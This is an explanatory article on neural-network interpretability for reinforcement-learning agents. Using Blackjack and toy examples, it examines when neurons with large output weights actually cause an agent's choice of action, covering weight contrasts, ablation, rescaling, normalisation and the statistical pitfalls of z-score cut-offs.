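# Do neurons with large output weights cause an agent's choice of action?

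## How a network chooses an action, and what it means for a neuron to cause the choice

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a game and collects rewards, and training adjusts it to collect more. In most modern agents, a neural network chooses the actions. Its choices depend on thousands or millions of learned numbers, called weights, so the code doesn't show why the agent fires a torpedo or asks for another card.

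A common way to explain an agent's choice of action is to examine the last layer of neurons before the network's output. Each of these neurons has a weight into every possible action. A researcher picks the neurons with the largest weights into the action the agent took, works out which situations make them active, and concludes that the agent took that action because it was in such a situation. This conclusion is correct for some networks and wrong for others. Telling these networks apart requires a little arithmetic and a precise definition of cause.

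### From the state to a score for each action

The network receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the situation, such as the player's total and the dealer's card in a card game, or the pixels of the last few frames in a video game. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, describes the arithmetic of a plain network of this kind. The first hidden layer multiplies the state by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each result, and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The resulting numbers are the activations of that layer's neurons. Each later hidden layer does the same to the activations of the layer before it. The output layer also multiplies and adds, but it keeps negative results and has one output per action.

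Write h_j for the activation of neuron j in the last hidden layer. The action score of action a, also called its logit, is then

z_a = Σ_j w_aj h_j + b_a

The network computes the score for action a by multiplying each neuron's activation h_j by its output weight w_aj to that action, adding up the products, and adding the action's bias b_a. Neuron j contributes w_aj h_j to the score, so a neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing, however large its weight.

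*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which ends in this way. It takes in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, has 256 neurons in its last hidden layer, and gives a score to each available action. The number of actions ranges from 4 to 18, depending on the game. With 18 actions, the network has 4,608 output weights. The Atari network in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still has this layout, with 512 neurons in the last hidden layer.

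In a Q-network, an action's score estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore. In the evaluation of the 2013 agent, this happened on 5 per cent of steps. Neurons don't cause these random moves, so anyone studying the agent's choices has to leave them out.

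Other agents have a policy network, whose scores need not be estimates of anything. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The agent then picks an action at random according to those probabilities, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as a way to balance known good actions against untried ones. For such an agent, "the neuron caused the choice" can only mean that the neuron made the choice more probable.

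### Why only the differences count

Add 100 to every score and the highest score is still the highest. The softmax probabilities stay put as well, because the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels, as *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out in passing. So the choice depends only on how far apart the scores are. Subtracting the score of a rival action b from that of action a gives

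z_a − z_b = Σ_j (w_aj − w_bj) h_j + (b_a − b_b)

The difference w_aj − w_bj is the neuron's weight contrast between actions a and b. The score margin is the chosen action's score minus the score of its best rival. If a change pushes the margin below zero, an agent that picks the highest-scoring action will pick a different one.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) reported in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a trained agent's best action in the game Seaquest scored only about 0.04 higher than the second best on average, while the average value of a state was about 15. Nearly all of each score is common to all the actions. Their network therefore computes the value of the state in one stream and the differences between actions in another, and only the second stream is needed to choose an action. In an ordinary network, the same neurons contribute to both,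 and a neuron can add a great deal to the chosen action's score without affecting the choice if it adds as much to the other actions' scores.

In blackjack, the player either sticks or hits (takes another card). Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN agent on the game and listed the output weights of several neurons. Neuron 28, active mainly when the player holds 17 to 21, has a weight of 0.37 to stick and 0.16 to hit. It raises both scores, with a contrast of 0.21 in favour of sticking. On a hand of 20 against a dealer's 9, its activation was 2.04, so it added about 0.43 to stick's lead.

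Neuron 13 in the same agent is active mainly on totals of 6 to 10, and has weights of −0.81 to stick and −0.35 to hit. It lowers both scores, but it lowers the score for sticking more, so it favours hitting by 0.46 per unit of activation. This is more than twice the contrast of neuron 28, yet a search for large positive weights to hit would miss neuron 13.

In a game with 18 actions, each neuron has 17 contrasts, one between the chosen action and each alternative. A neuron that affects the choice between left and right may have no effect on the choice between left and fire. Which contrast matters at a given moment depends on which alternative scores close to the chosen action.

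### The inference and its three steps

The argument from weights to explanation is that a neuron with a large weight into an action drives that action, so whatever the neuron detects explains the choice. Jiang and colleagues come close to making the first inference when they write that the weights of their Blackjack neurons "indicate their contribution to action selection", but they also tested what happens when the agent's situation changes.

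All three steps hold in some networks. Gross has a large language model write the weights of small networks without any training, and shows how such a network can contain a rule like "if the first feature is at least 3 and the second at least 2, select action a". The features are whole numbers, so for a threshold c, the difference relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c) equals 1 when f is at least c and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can therefore test one condition. A neuron in the next layer adds the results of the two tests and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A large weight connects this neuron to action a. If that weight outweighs all other contributions to the scores, the neuron drives the action, and its rule explains the choice.

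Here the inference works because someone designed the network that way. Gradient descent, the usual training method, only adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the agent's results. Nothing in this procedure ensures that one neuron handles one rule, or that the size of a weight reflects the neuron's importance.

### Four claims in one phrase

"This neuron drives the action" can mean at least four things:

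1. The neuron has a large output weight to the action.
2. The neuron tends to be active when the agent takes the action.
3. With a different activation in this neuron, the agent would have chosen differently in this situation.
4. The neuron makes a difference to the agent's choices across the situations it meets.

The four claims about connection, correlation, this choice and choices in general each need different evidence. Reading the weights is enough to check whether the neuron is connected to the action, and recording activations and actions is enough to check whether they are correlated. Someone has to change the neuron and see what the agent does to find out whether it caused this choice, and has to repeat that over a fair sample of situations to find out whether it causes the agent's choices in general.

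A Blackjack neuron can easily satisfy one claim and fail another. A neuron with an enormous weight contrast for sticking adds nothing to the decision on a hand where it is inactive. A neuron that responds to high totals and has equal weights to both actions will be active nearly every time the agent sticks, because the agent sticks on high totals, but removing it would change no choice. The hand causes both the neuron's activity and the action. A neuron may also determine the action on one close hand but make no difference on the hundreds of hands where the agent strongly favors one action.

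The research literature makes similar distinctions. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) separates information that an observer can find in a network's activations from information the network uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims about networks by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened in this very case). Counterfactual claims are hard to test in medicine because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. With a network that has no randomness, though, a researcher can feed in the same state again, change one activation and read the new scores.

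### Intervening on a neuron

The notion of cause used here goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. As *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) presents it, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. We can test this for a neuron with an intervention, written do(h_j = v), which sets the neuron's activation to a chosen value v during the computation and leaves the input unchanged. Waiting for a state in which h_j happens to equal v, or dealing the agent another hand, is not an intervention on the neuron, because the other neurons will usually have different values too.

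*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes an intervention on a neuron using a graph in which every activation is a node, with arrows from the nodes that determine it. The intervention cuts the arrows into the chosen neuron and replaces its formula with a constant. All the other formulas stay the same.

The effect of the intervention on a choice is the margin before minus the margin after:

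effect = m(x) − m(x | do(h_j = v))

Here x is the state and m is the margin between the chosen action and a rival. The choice between those two actions flips when the effect is larger than the original margin. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applies the same test to language models, which score pieces of text instead of actions. For a neuron in the last hidden layer of a plain network, the effect can easily be calculated in advance as the weight contrast times (h_j − v).

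In the hand of 20, neuron 28 adds 0.43 to the lead of sticking over hitting. Suppose other neurons reduce the total lead to 0.30. Setting neuron 28 to zero, which is one kind of ablation (removing a neuron's normal signal), changes the lead to −0.13, and the agent hits. If the total lead is instead 1.50, the same ablation leaves 1.07, and the agent still sticks. The neuron's weight and activation are the same in both cases; only the rest of the network differs. If the scores in the first case came from a policy network with a softmax, the ablation would lower the probability of sticking from 57 to 47 per cent, and there would be no sharp line between causing the choice and not causing it.

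A claim that a neuron caused a choice is always a comparison with some other value the neuron might have had, so the value v matters as well. At v = 1, the neuron would still add 0.21, the margin would be about 0.08, and the agent would stick even in the close case.

For choices in general, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, average the effect over a set of inputs that represent a behaviour. This average can be large even when no action changes. If the agent sticks by a margin of 2 on every hand and a neuron contributes 0.43 to that margin each time, the average effect is 0.43 but no decision changes. A neuron that is inactive on 99 hands and determines the action on one has a tiny average effect but changes a decision. It therefore makes sense to report both the average effect and how often the action changes.

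### Direct and total effect

Neurons in earlier layers act on the scores through later neurons, so intervening on one has both a total effect and a direct effect. The total effect is the change in the output when every later neuron recomputes its activation from the changed value. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter holds all other neurons at their original values, so the intervention can reach the output only through the neuron's own connection to it.

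In a plain network, the direct and total effects of a neuron in the last hidden layer are equal, because no later neuron stands between it and the scores. A neuron in an earlier layer has no connection of its own to the output, so its direct effect is zero, though its total effect may be large. In a language model, each layer adds its result to a running sum that later layers read and that leads to the output, so an early component can affect the output both directly and through later components. McGrath and colleagues show that calculating a component's contribution from the output weights corresponds to the direct effect, while ablating the component measures the total effect.

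In a game, a neuron can also have an effect outside the network, because a different action leads to a different next state. A neuron with a small effect on a single decision can therefore have a very large effect on how the game ends.

Papers define these terms differently. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), the cause is a change to the input, and "direct effect" means the part of that change's influence that bypasses the neuron. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also starts from a change to the input and treats neurons as mediators. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the difference in output before and after setting a neuron to another value, which is McGrath and colleagues' "total effect" with the sign reversed.

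### Necessary and sufficient

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the experimenter replaces all activations outside the set with reference values, such as those from an input that does not call for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of the network's performance on the behaviour that is lost when the set is removed, and sufficiency as the share that remains when only the set keeps its normal activations.

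Even in Blackjack, a neuron can be sufficient for a choice without being necessary. Suppose neuron 28 and a second neuron each add 0.43 to the margin by which sticking leads hitting, and everything else, including biases, subtracts 0.30, both normally and under the reference values. The margin is then 0.56. Switching off either neuron leaves a margin of 0.13, so the agent still sticks, and neither neuron is necessary. Each is sufficient, because it keeps sticking ahead when the other is off. The agent hits only when both are switched off.

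If everything else now subtracts 0.60, the margin is 0.26, and switching off either neuron lowers it to −0.17. Both neurons have become necessary for the choice and neither is sufficient, even though their own weights and activations have not changed.

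## What can be deduced from the output weights alone

Neuron 28 was necessary for sticking in one version of the Blackjack example and unnecessary in another, although its output weights were the same in both. So we can't tell from output weights alone whether a neuron caused a choice. In a plain network, however, they determine one causal quantity exactly.

### The effect of one unit of activation

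If an experimenter raises the activation of neuron j in the last hidden layer by d and leaves the rest of the layer alone, the margin between actions a and b changes by

Δm = (w_aj − w_bj) d

The formula is exact for any d, in any state, whatever the other neurons' activations are, because the output layer only multiplies and adds. The weight contrast is the causal effect of one extra unit of activation on the margin. Subtracting two entries of the weight matrix gives the same number as running the intervention.

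A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so a neuron with a positive contrast between a and b either adds to a's lead over b or has no effect on it. In the Blackjack agent of Jiang and colleagues, neuron 6 is active on most totals other than 9, 10 and 11. Its weights are 0.08 to stick and −0.19 to hit, so its activity never favours hitting.

For the choice to switch from a to b, the neuron's activation has to move by more than m / |w_aj − w_bj| in the direction that lowers a's score relative to b's. The output weights give only the denominator. The margin m depends on the state and on every other neuron, and how far this neuron's activation moves depends on the earlier layers.

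### Four neurons and two actions

Consider an agent that can go left or right. Its last hidden layer has four neurons, and its biases are zero.

| Neuron | Weight to Left | Weight to Right | Contrast | Activation | Added to Left's lead | Left's lead with the neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
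| D | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

Left scores 2.0 + 0 + 1.5 − 0.6 = 2.9 and Right scores 2.0 + 0 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4, so the agent goes left by a margin of 0.5.

Neurons A and B have the largest weights into Left, but setting either of them to zero changes nothing. Neuron C has a weight of only 0.3, but Right wins by 1.5 when C is set to zero. Neuron D reduces Left's lead, which rises to 2.0 when D is set to zero.

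No change to B alone can make this agent go right in this state. B has the largest contrast, so it would need the smallest change to overturn the choice, a drop of just over 0.25, but it is already at zero and a ReLU's output can't be negative. C would have to fall from 5 to below 3.75, or D would have to rise from 3 to above 4. A could take any value without changing the choice.

### Equal weights cancel

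Neuron A adds 2.0 to both scores, so it has no effect on the margin. Its two weights could be 200 instead of 2.0 and the agent would choose the same actions. In general, adding the same number to all of a neuron's output weights leaves every contrast unchanged, so it can't affect the agent's choices.

Q-networks are likely to contain neurons like A, because every action's score includes the value of the state. Wang and colleagues tested a network that estimates this value and the differences between actions in separate streams. In the driving game Enduro, the value estimate depended on the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the score display. The estimate of differences between actions depended little on the picture until a car was immediately ahead. In an ordinary Q-network, a neuron that detects distant traffic could well have large weights to every action and barely affect the steering.

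Using the contrast instead of the raw weight avoids this problem. In the Blackjack agent, neuron 28 has a much larger weight to stick (0.37) than neuron 6 (0.08), but its contrast in favour of sticking is smaller (0.21, compared with 0.27 for neuron 6). Jiang and colleagues describe neuron 60, which is active mainly on totals of 20 or 21 against a dealer's 10, as a "value suppressor" for hands that are almost lost. Its weights are −0.148 to stick and −0.268 to hit, so it also favours sticking, by 0.12 per unit of activation.

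With three or more actions, a neuron can favor neither of two actions and still decide the choice. Suppose the four-neuron agent has a third action, Fire, which gets a score of 2.0 from its bias and has no weights from any neuron. The agent still goes left, but setting A to zero lowers Left to 0.9 and Right to 0.4, so the agent fires. Subtracting a neuron's average weight over all actions removes what the weights have in common, but the difference between its weights for the chosen action and each serious alternative still needs to be checked separately.

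### Silent and constant neurons

Neuron B has the largest contrast in the example but contributes nothing, because its activation is zero. The same happens in the Blackjack agent on a hand of 17 against a dealer's 9. Neuron 13 has the largest contrast of the five neurons that Jiang and colleagues list, but its value before the ReLU is −6.89, so its activation is zero.

Some neurons are inactive in nearly every state. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tracked DQN agents on Atari games and found that the percentage of dormant neurons, those with an activity score below a threshold, rose steadily throughout training. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* describes an agent trained to make a simulated ant walk, whose performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Most of its neurons went dormant while the average size of its weights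 kept growing, so a large weight in such a network is poor evidence that the neuron is doing anything.

Multiplying the weight by the activation removes silent neurons from the list. To find idle neurons and reset them, the ant study uses a similar measure, a running average of the size of each neuron's activation times the summed sizes of its outgoing weights. For the state in the table, the unaveraged version gives 4.0 for A, 0 for B, 2.0 for C and 1.5 for D. This removes B, but A now ranks first because the measure adds the sizes of the weights and never subtracts one weight from another. Adding the sizes is reasonable for finding idle neurons, but explaining a choice requires the contrast times the activation, which is the amount each neuron adds to Left's lead in the table.

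Constant neurons are harder to spot. Suppose C has an activation of 5 in every state the agent meets. It then always adds 1.5 to Left and subtracts 0.5 from Right, as a bias would. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves that deleting such a neuron and adding its constant contributions to the biases gives the same outputs for every input. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same step to remove neurons without any loss. Setting C to zero flips the choice in the example, so C causes the choice compared with an activation of zero. But C can't explain why the agent goes left in this state and right in another, because it contributes the same amount in both.

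The solution is to measure how far the activation is from its average, which for a single state means multiplying the contrast by the activation minus its mean. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the ant study, corrects its measure this way. With this correction, even a silent neuron can count as influential. If B's activation averages 0.5, its silence in the current state counts 1.0 against Left compared with a typical state.

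To cover many states at once, multiply the contrast by the standard deviation of the activation. Asiaee derives a close relative of this measure. Replacing neuron j's activation with its mean (a form of ablation) changes the score of action a by w_aj times the distance from the mean. Squaring this, averaging over states and adding up over the actions gives

score_j = Var(h_j) · Σ_a w_aj²

The formula gives a constant neuron a value of zero. It can still give a neuron like A a high value, because it counts any change in the action scores, including one that is the same for every action. Replacing the sum of squared weights with the squared contrast fixes this for a choice between two actions.

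### Rescaling a neuron changes its weights but not the policy

For any positive number c, relu(cz) = c · relu(z). So if someone multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by c, its activation becomes c times as large in every state. Dividing its output weights by c then restores the original contribution:

(w_aj / c) · (c h_j) = w_aj h_j

Every score stays the same in every state, and so does the policy. Applying this rescaling to C with c = 0.1 reduces its activation from 5 to 0.5 and changes its weights to 3.0 and −1.0. C now has both the largest weight into Left and the largest contrast in the layer, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. A suitable c could put any neuron with a positive weight into Left at the top of the list.

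Rescaling a neuron's output weights changes the contrast by the same factor, so using the contrast doesn't help. Rescaling doesn't change the contrast's sign or the ratio between one neuron's weights to different actions, but it makes comparing the sizes of two neurons' weights meaningless. The product of a neuron's weight and its activation, or of its weight and the activation's standard deviation, stays the same because the activation changes by the inverse factor.

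Asiaee tried this on an image classifier with 256 neurons in its last hidden layer, using a random factor between 0.01 and 100 for each neuron, and tested whether each ranking selected the same half of the neurons before and after rescaling. Two random halves share about 64 of the 192 neurons that appear in either, an overlap of one third. Ranking by weight size gave an overlap of 0.36, and ranking by the variance of the activations gave 0.35. Ranking by the score that combines the two gave 1.00.

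Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, found a similar failure in programs that recognise a picture from the weights of a small ReLU network trained to draw it. One program, which used summary statistics of the weights, identified 96.7 per cent of 120 test shapes. After the researchers reordered and rescaled the neurons without changing the drawings, it identified 24.2 per cent, where guessing among the six kinds of shape would give about 17. When they first scaled each neuron's incoming weights and bias to a combined length of 1, and scaled its output weight to compensate, accuracy was 97.5 per cent both before and after the changes. This method needs the incoming weights as well as the output weights, and it doesn't reveal how active a neuron is.

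*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) compared removing the smallest weights with a method that is unaffected by rescaling. The two worked equally well on the network in its original form. After random rescaling, the weight-size method removed different weights and accuracy fell sharply. People don't normally rescale an agent at random before trying to explain it, so these experiments don't show that weight size is misleading in a network straight from training.

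Training can also set the scale of the output weights. Suppose it penalises the squares of the weights, and a neuron has incoming weights of length p and outgoing weights of length q. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c makes the neuron's penalty c²p² + q²/c², which is lowest when the two rescaled lengths are equal. Training therefore pushes every neuron towards equal lengths. This makes comparisons between neurons less arbitrary, but a neuron with large output weights can still be inactive, have a constant activation, or affect all the actions equally.

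### Neurons that cancel one another

C adds 2.0 to Left's lead and D takes away 1.5, so together they add only 0.5. No measure computed for one neuron at a time can detect this cancellation. An extreme case is two neurons that always have the same activation, with contrasts of 5 and −5. Each has a large contrast, a large contribution and, if its activation varies, a large spread. Zeroing one of them when both are active can change the choice, even though their contributions cancel in every state.

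Write k_j for the contrast of neuron j. The variance of the margin over many states is

Var(m) = Σ_j k_j² Var(h_j) + Σ_{i≠j} k_i k_j Cov(h_i, h_j)

The first sum contains the single-neuron measures. The second depends on which neurons are active together, and for the cancelling pair it cancels the first completely. Asiaee had a related problem when replacing many neurons with constants at once. Choosing the best constant for each neuron separately ignored their interactions, and refitting all the constants together reduced the damage. To deal with cancellation, a researcher has to add up the contributions of a group or intervene on the whole group.

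### Which repair cures which failure

The table below shows each measure for the four neurons, assuming their activations over many states have standard deviations of 2.0 for A, 0.5 for B, 0 for C and 1.0 for D.

| Measure | Ranked first for Left | Ignores equal weights | Ignores neurons silent in this state | Ignores constant neurons | Unaffected by rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight | A | no | no | no | no |
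| Contrast | B | yes | no | no | no |
| Weight × activation | A | no | yes | no | yes |
| Contrast × activation | C | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Weight × standard deviation | A | no | no | yes | yes |
| Contrast × standard deviation | B | yes | no | yes | yes |

Neuron C has the largest contrast times activation, so it contributes most to Left's lead in this state. Neuron B contributes nothing in this state, but it has the largest contrast times standard deviation, so it accounts for more of the variation in the lead across states than any other neuron.

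Even the right product has to be compared with the margin. If no score changes by more than ε, a choice with a margin above 2ε stays the same, since the chosen action can lose at most ε and its rival can gain at most ε. Asiaee extends this to a set of states, showing that if every margin is at least γ and the average squared change in the scores is D, at least 1 − 4D/γ² of the choices stay the same. With D = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, that is 84 per cent. With the same D and γ = 0.04, the average gap between the two best actions in Seaquest, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing.

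### Earlier layers

The exact formula holds only if only multiplication and addition come between the neuron and the scores. A neuron in an earlier layer affects the scores through later ReLUs, each of which passes on a change only while it is active.

Suppose the layer before the four neurons also contains a neuron E, with an activation of 2. E has a weight of 1 into C, whose other inputs add up to 3, and a weight of 3 into B, whose other inputs add up to −10. C's total input is therefore 5, and B's is −4, so B outputs 0. If we multiply the weights along each path and add the results, we would expect one more unit of E to raise Left's lead by 1 × 0.4 + 3 × 2.0 = 6.4. The real increase is 0.4, because B's input only rises to −1. A second unit raises B's input to 2, which activates B and brings the total increase to 4.8, twelve times the increase from the first unit alone.

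An early neuron's effect on the scores per unit of activation is a sum over the paths to the scores along which every later neuron is active, with each path contributing the product of its weights. These paths change with the state and with the size of the intervention, so an early neuron has no single contrast that holds in every state.

### Normalisation before the output

Some networks rescale the whole last layer before computing the scores. One method, layer normalisation, subtracts the layer's mean from each value, divides by the layer's standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and bias to each value. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses it directly before the output in agents that control simulated robots. The three other designs in the paper's comparison, including a plain network, have no normalisation at that point, so whether the exact formula applies depends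 on the agent's architecture.

Subtracting the mean and applying the learned weights and biases are harmless, because a researcher can absorb them into the output weights and biases. The division is the problem because its divisor depends on every neuron, so changing one neuron changes what all the others contribute.

A simpler version of normalisation divides the activations by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. For the four-neuron agent, the divisor is √((1 + 0 + 25 + 9)/4) = 2.96, which shrinks the margin from 0.5 to 0.169. Raising A from 1 to 10 increases the divisor to 5.79 and reduces the margin to 0.086, even though A has a contrast of zero. If all the biases are zero, this can't change the choice, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the same score highest. But if the biases favour Right by 0.1, raising A moves the margin from 0.069 to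 −0.014 and changes the choice to Right.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this problem in language models, which usually normalise before their output. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text. For each head in GPT-2 Small, the study compared the exact direct effect on the score of the correct next token with an estimate from the output weights that holds the divisor fixed. The average error was 49 per cent of the average effect. The error was zero after the researchers replaced the changing divisors with constants and briefly retrained the model.

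Individual neurons can also act mainly through the divisor. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a last-layer neuron whose output weight vector is the 15th longest in its model. It affected the scores more uniformly across tokens than any other neuron did.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how such neurons operate. In GPT-2 Small, each last-layer neuron adds a vector of 768 numbers to the model's running sum. The model then normalises the sum, and a matrix converts the result into scores for 50,257 tokens. The neurons they studied add to the sum almost entirely in directions that the matrix maps to nearly zero, so their large output hardly affects the scores directly. But it increases the divisor used in normalisation, which pushes all the scores closer together. The model becomes less confident but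 usually still predicts the same token.

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, Stolfo and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect with a fixed divisor and the full effect. For six of the confidence neurons, the difference was substantial, and in some cases the fixed-divisor effect was only a small fraction of the full effect. Ignoring the divisor was therefore acceptable for typical neurons but not for neurons with unusually large output weights, which a search by weight size would select first.

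## Z-score cut-offs on weights

A search by weight size has to stop somewhere, and one way to draw the line is with a z-score. Take the output weights from all the neurons in the last hidden layer to action a, and compute their mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a. The z-score of neuron j's weight is

z_aj = (w_aj − μ_a) / σ_a

The rule keeps every neuron whose weight is more than 2, or 3, standard deviations from the mean. The Blackjack agent of Jiang and colleagues has 64 neurons in each hidden layer. If the 64 weights to the stick action have a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.20, neuron 28, with a weight of 0.37, has a z-score of 2.1, and neuron 13, with a weight of −0.81, has a z-score of −3.8. A cut-off of 2 keeps both neurons, while a cut-off of 3 keeps only neuron 13.

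### Cut-offs in published work

No published study of a game-playing agent appears to select neurons by the z-scores of their output weights. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons that were active in 5 per cent or fewer of 10,000 sampled states and chose examples from the rest, without setting a numerical cut-off on weights. The most similar methods apply a z-score cut-off to other weights or use one for another purpose.

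*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that has a language model's architecture and predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers compared each neuron's input weights with directions in the model's internal state that represent facts about the board, such as "this square is empty", and kept similarities more than two standard deviations from the mean. This cut-off identifies the squares a neuron responds to, but not the moves it makes more likely. The researchers tested the neurons' effects separately, by ablation.

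In *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Gupta, Aravindan and colleagues shrank image classifiers by removing every weight in each layer whose absolute value was below α standard deviations, with α between 0 and 2.2. A DQN agent chose α, but the removed weights were the classifier's. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution around zero, α = 2.2 removes 97 per cent of them. The researchers measured accuracy after retraining, so their results show how well the remaining weights can compensate rather than what the removed weights had been doing.

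The fullest test of a cut-off is *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021), a study of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The normalisation at the end of each BERT layer has one learned scaling factor and one learned bias for each dimension of the layer's output. The researchers selected a dimension if, in at least half of the layers, both numbers were at least three standard deviations from their means within the layer. For BERT-large, they lowered the requirement to a third of the layers. They lowered the cut-off to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a related model whose scaling factors had a different distribution.

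Two dimensions in BERT-base passed the three-standard-deviation cut-off. Setting their 48 weights to zero raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 weights of randomly chosen other dimensions raised it only to 2.31 on average. But zeroing outlying weights in the model's linear layers, also selected with a three-standard-deviation cut-off, didn't change performance significantly. Ablation was therefore needed to tell which of the selected weights affected performance.

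### What standardising keeps and what it removes

The formula subtracts the same number from every weight to an action and divides by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the order of the neurons. A z-score adds only how far each weight is from the others in the layer. A neuron that is silent, has a constant activation, or has equal weights to every action still ranks as high as it did by raw weight.

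Standardising also removes how much a unit of activation changes the margin, which is the one causal quantity that the output weights determine. Dividing every output weight in the layer by 1,000 leaves all the z-scores the same, but the neurons then hardly affect the action scores, and the biases determine almost every choice.

A large z-score doesn't guarantee a large weight. In a Q-network, every action's Q-value includes the value of the state, so the weights to an action may cluster around a number other than zero. If the weights have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a weight of 0.02 has a z-score of −3.2, and the rule selects a neuron that has almost no connection to the action.

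### How many neurons noise would select

In a normal distribution, 4.55 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, and 0.27 per cent lie more than three away. Applying the rule to weights that are nothing but normally distributed noise would select, on average, this many weights:

| Cut-off | 64 neurons, one action | 64 neurons, four actions | 512 neurons, 18 actions |
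|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 11.6 | 419 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 25 |

With four actions and a cut-off of 2, a researcher would have about 12 selections to explain, although some might involve the same neuron. With a cut-off of 3, the chance of at least one selection across the four actions is still about 50 per cent.

Such a list can look meaningful even if it is noise, because any neuron that is sometimes active will be active in only some situations, and we can usually find a way to describe them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis flagged parts of its brain as predictive of emotional situations. The paper repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film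 reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5 per cent significance level.

The counts in the table are for normally distributed weights. In a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, 1.4 per cent of values lie beyond three standard deviations, about five times as many as in a normal distribution. If the weights follow a skewed distribution such as the exponential, with many small values and a long tail of large ones, a cut-off of 2 selects about 3.2 of 64 weights, all above the mean, because no value lies more than one standard deviation below it.

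### A ceiling on the score and on the list

Among n values, the largest possible z-score is

(n − 1) / √n

which occurs when one value differs from all the others and the others are equal. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by n − 1; dividing by n makes the ceiling √(n − 1).) For 10 neurons the ceiling is 2.85, so a cut-off of 3 can't select anything, however extreme a weight is. A cut-off of 2 needs at least six neurons.

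A z-score cut-off can miss important neurons in small or mostly inactive layers. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that plays the video game Pong at expert level with three active neurons in the layer under study. No z-score among three values can exceed 1.15, so if the researcher compares only the active neurons, any higher cut-off selects none of them. Yet switching off one of the three cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4. Including the inactive neurons would raise the maximum possible z-score, but the result would then depend on the weights of neurons that do nothing.

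A z-score cut-off also limits how many neurons can pass. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any set of values can lie k or more standard deviations above the mean. For k = 3 this is 10 per cent, or six neurons out of 64. For k = 2 it is 20 per cent, or 12 neurons. If values far below the mean also count, the limit is 1/k² by Chebyshev's inequality, which allows seven neurons at a cut-off of 3 and 16 at a cut-off of 2.

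These limits hold for every distribution, so a short list is not evidence that only a few neurons affect the choice of action. If 20 of the 64 neurons contributed equally to the choice, neither cut-off could select all 20. Anyone who uses the rule is already assuming that the choice depends on a small minority of neurons.

### Masking

Large weights also raise the standard deviation, which lowers their z-scores. Suppose four of 64 weights equal 1.0, 30 equal 0.1, and 30 equal −0.1. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the four large weights have z-scores of 3.6, which is above a cut-off of 3.

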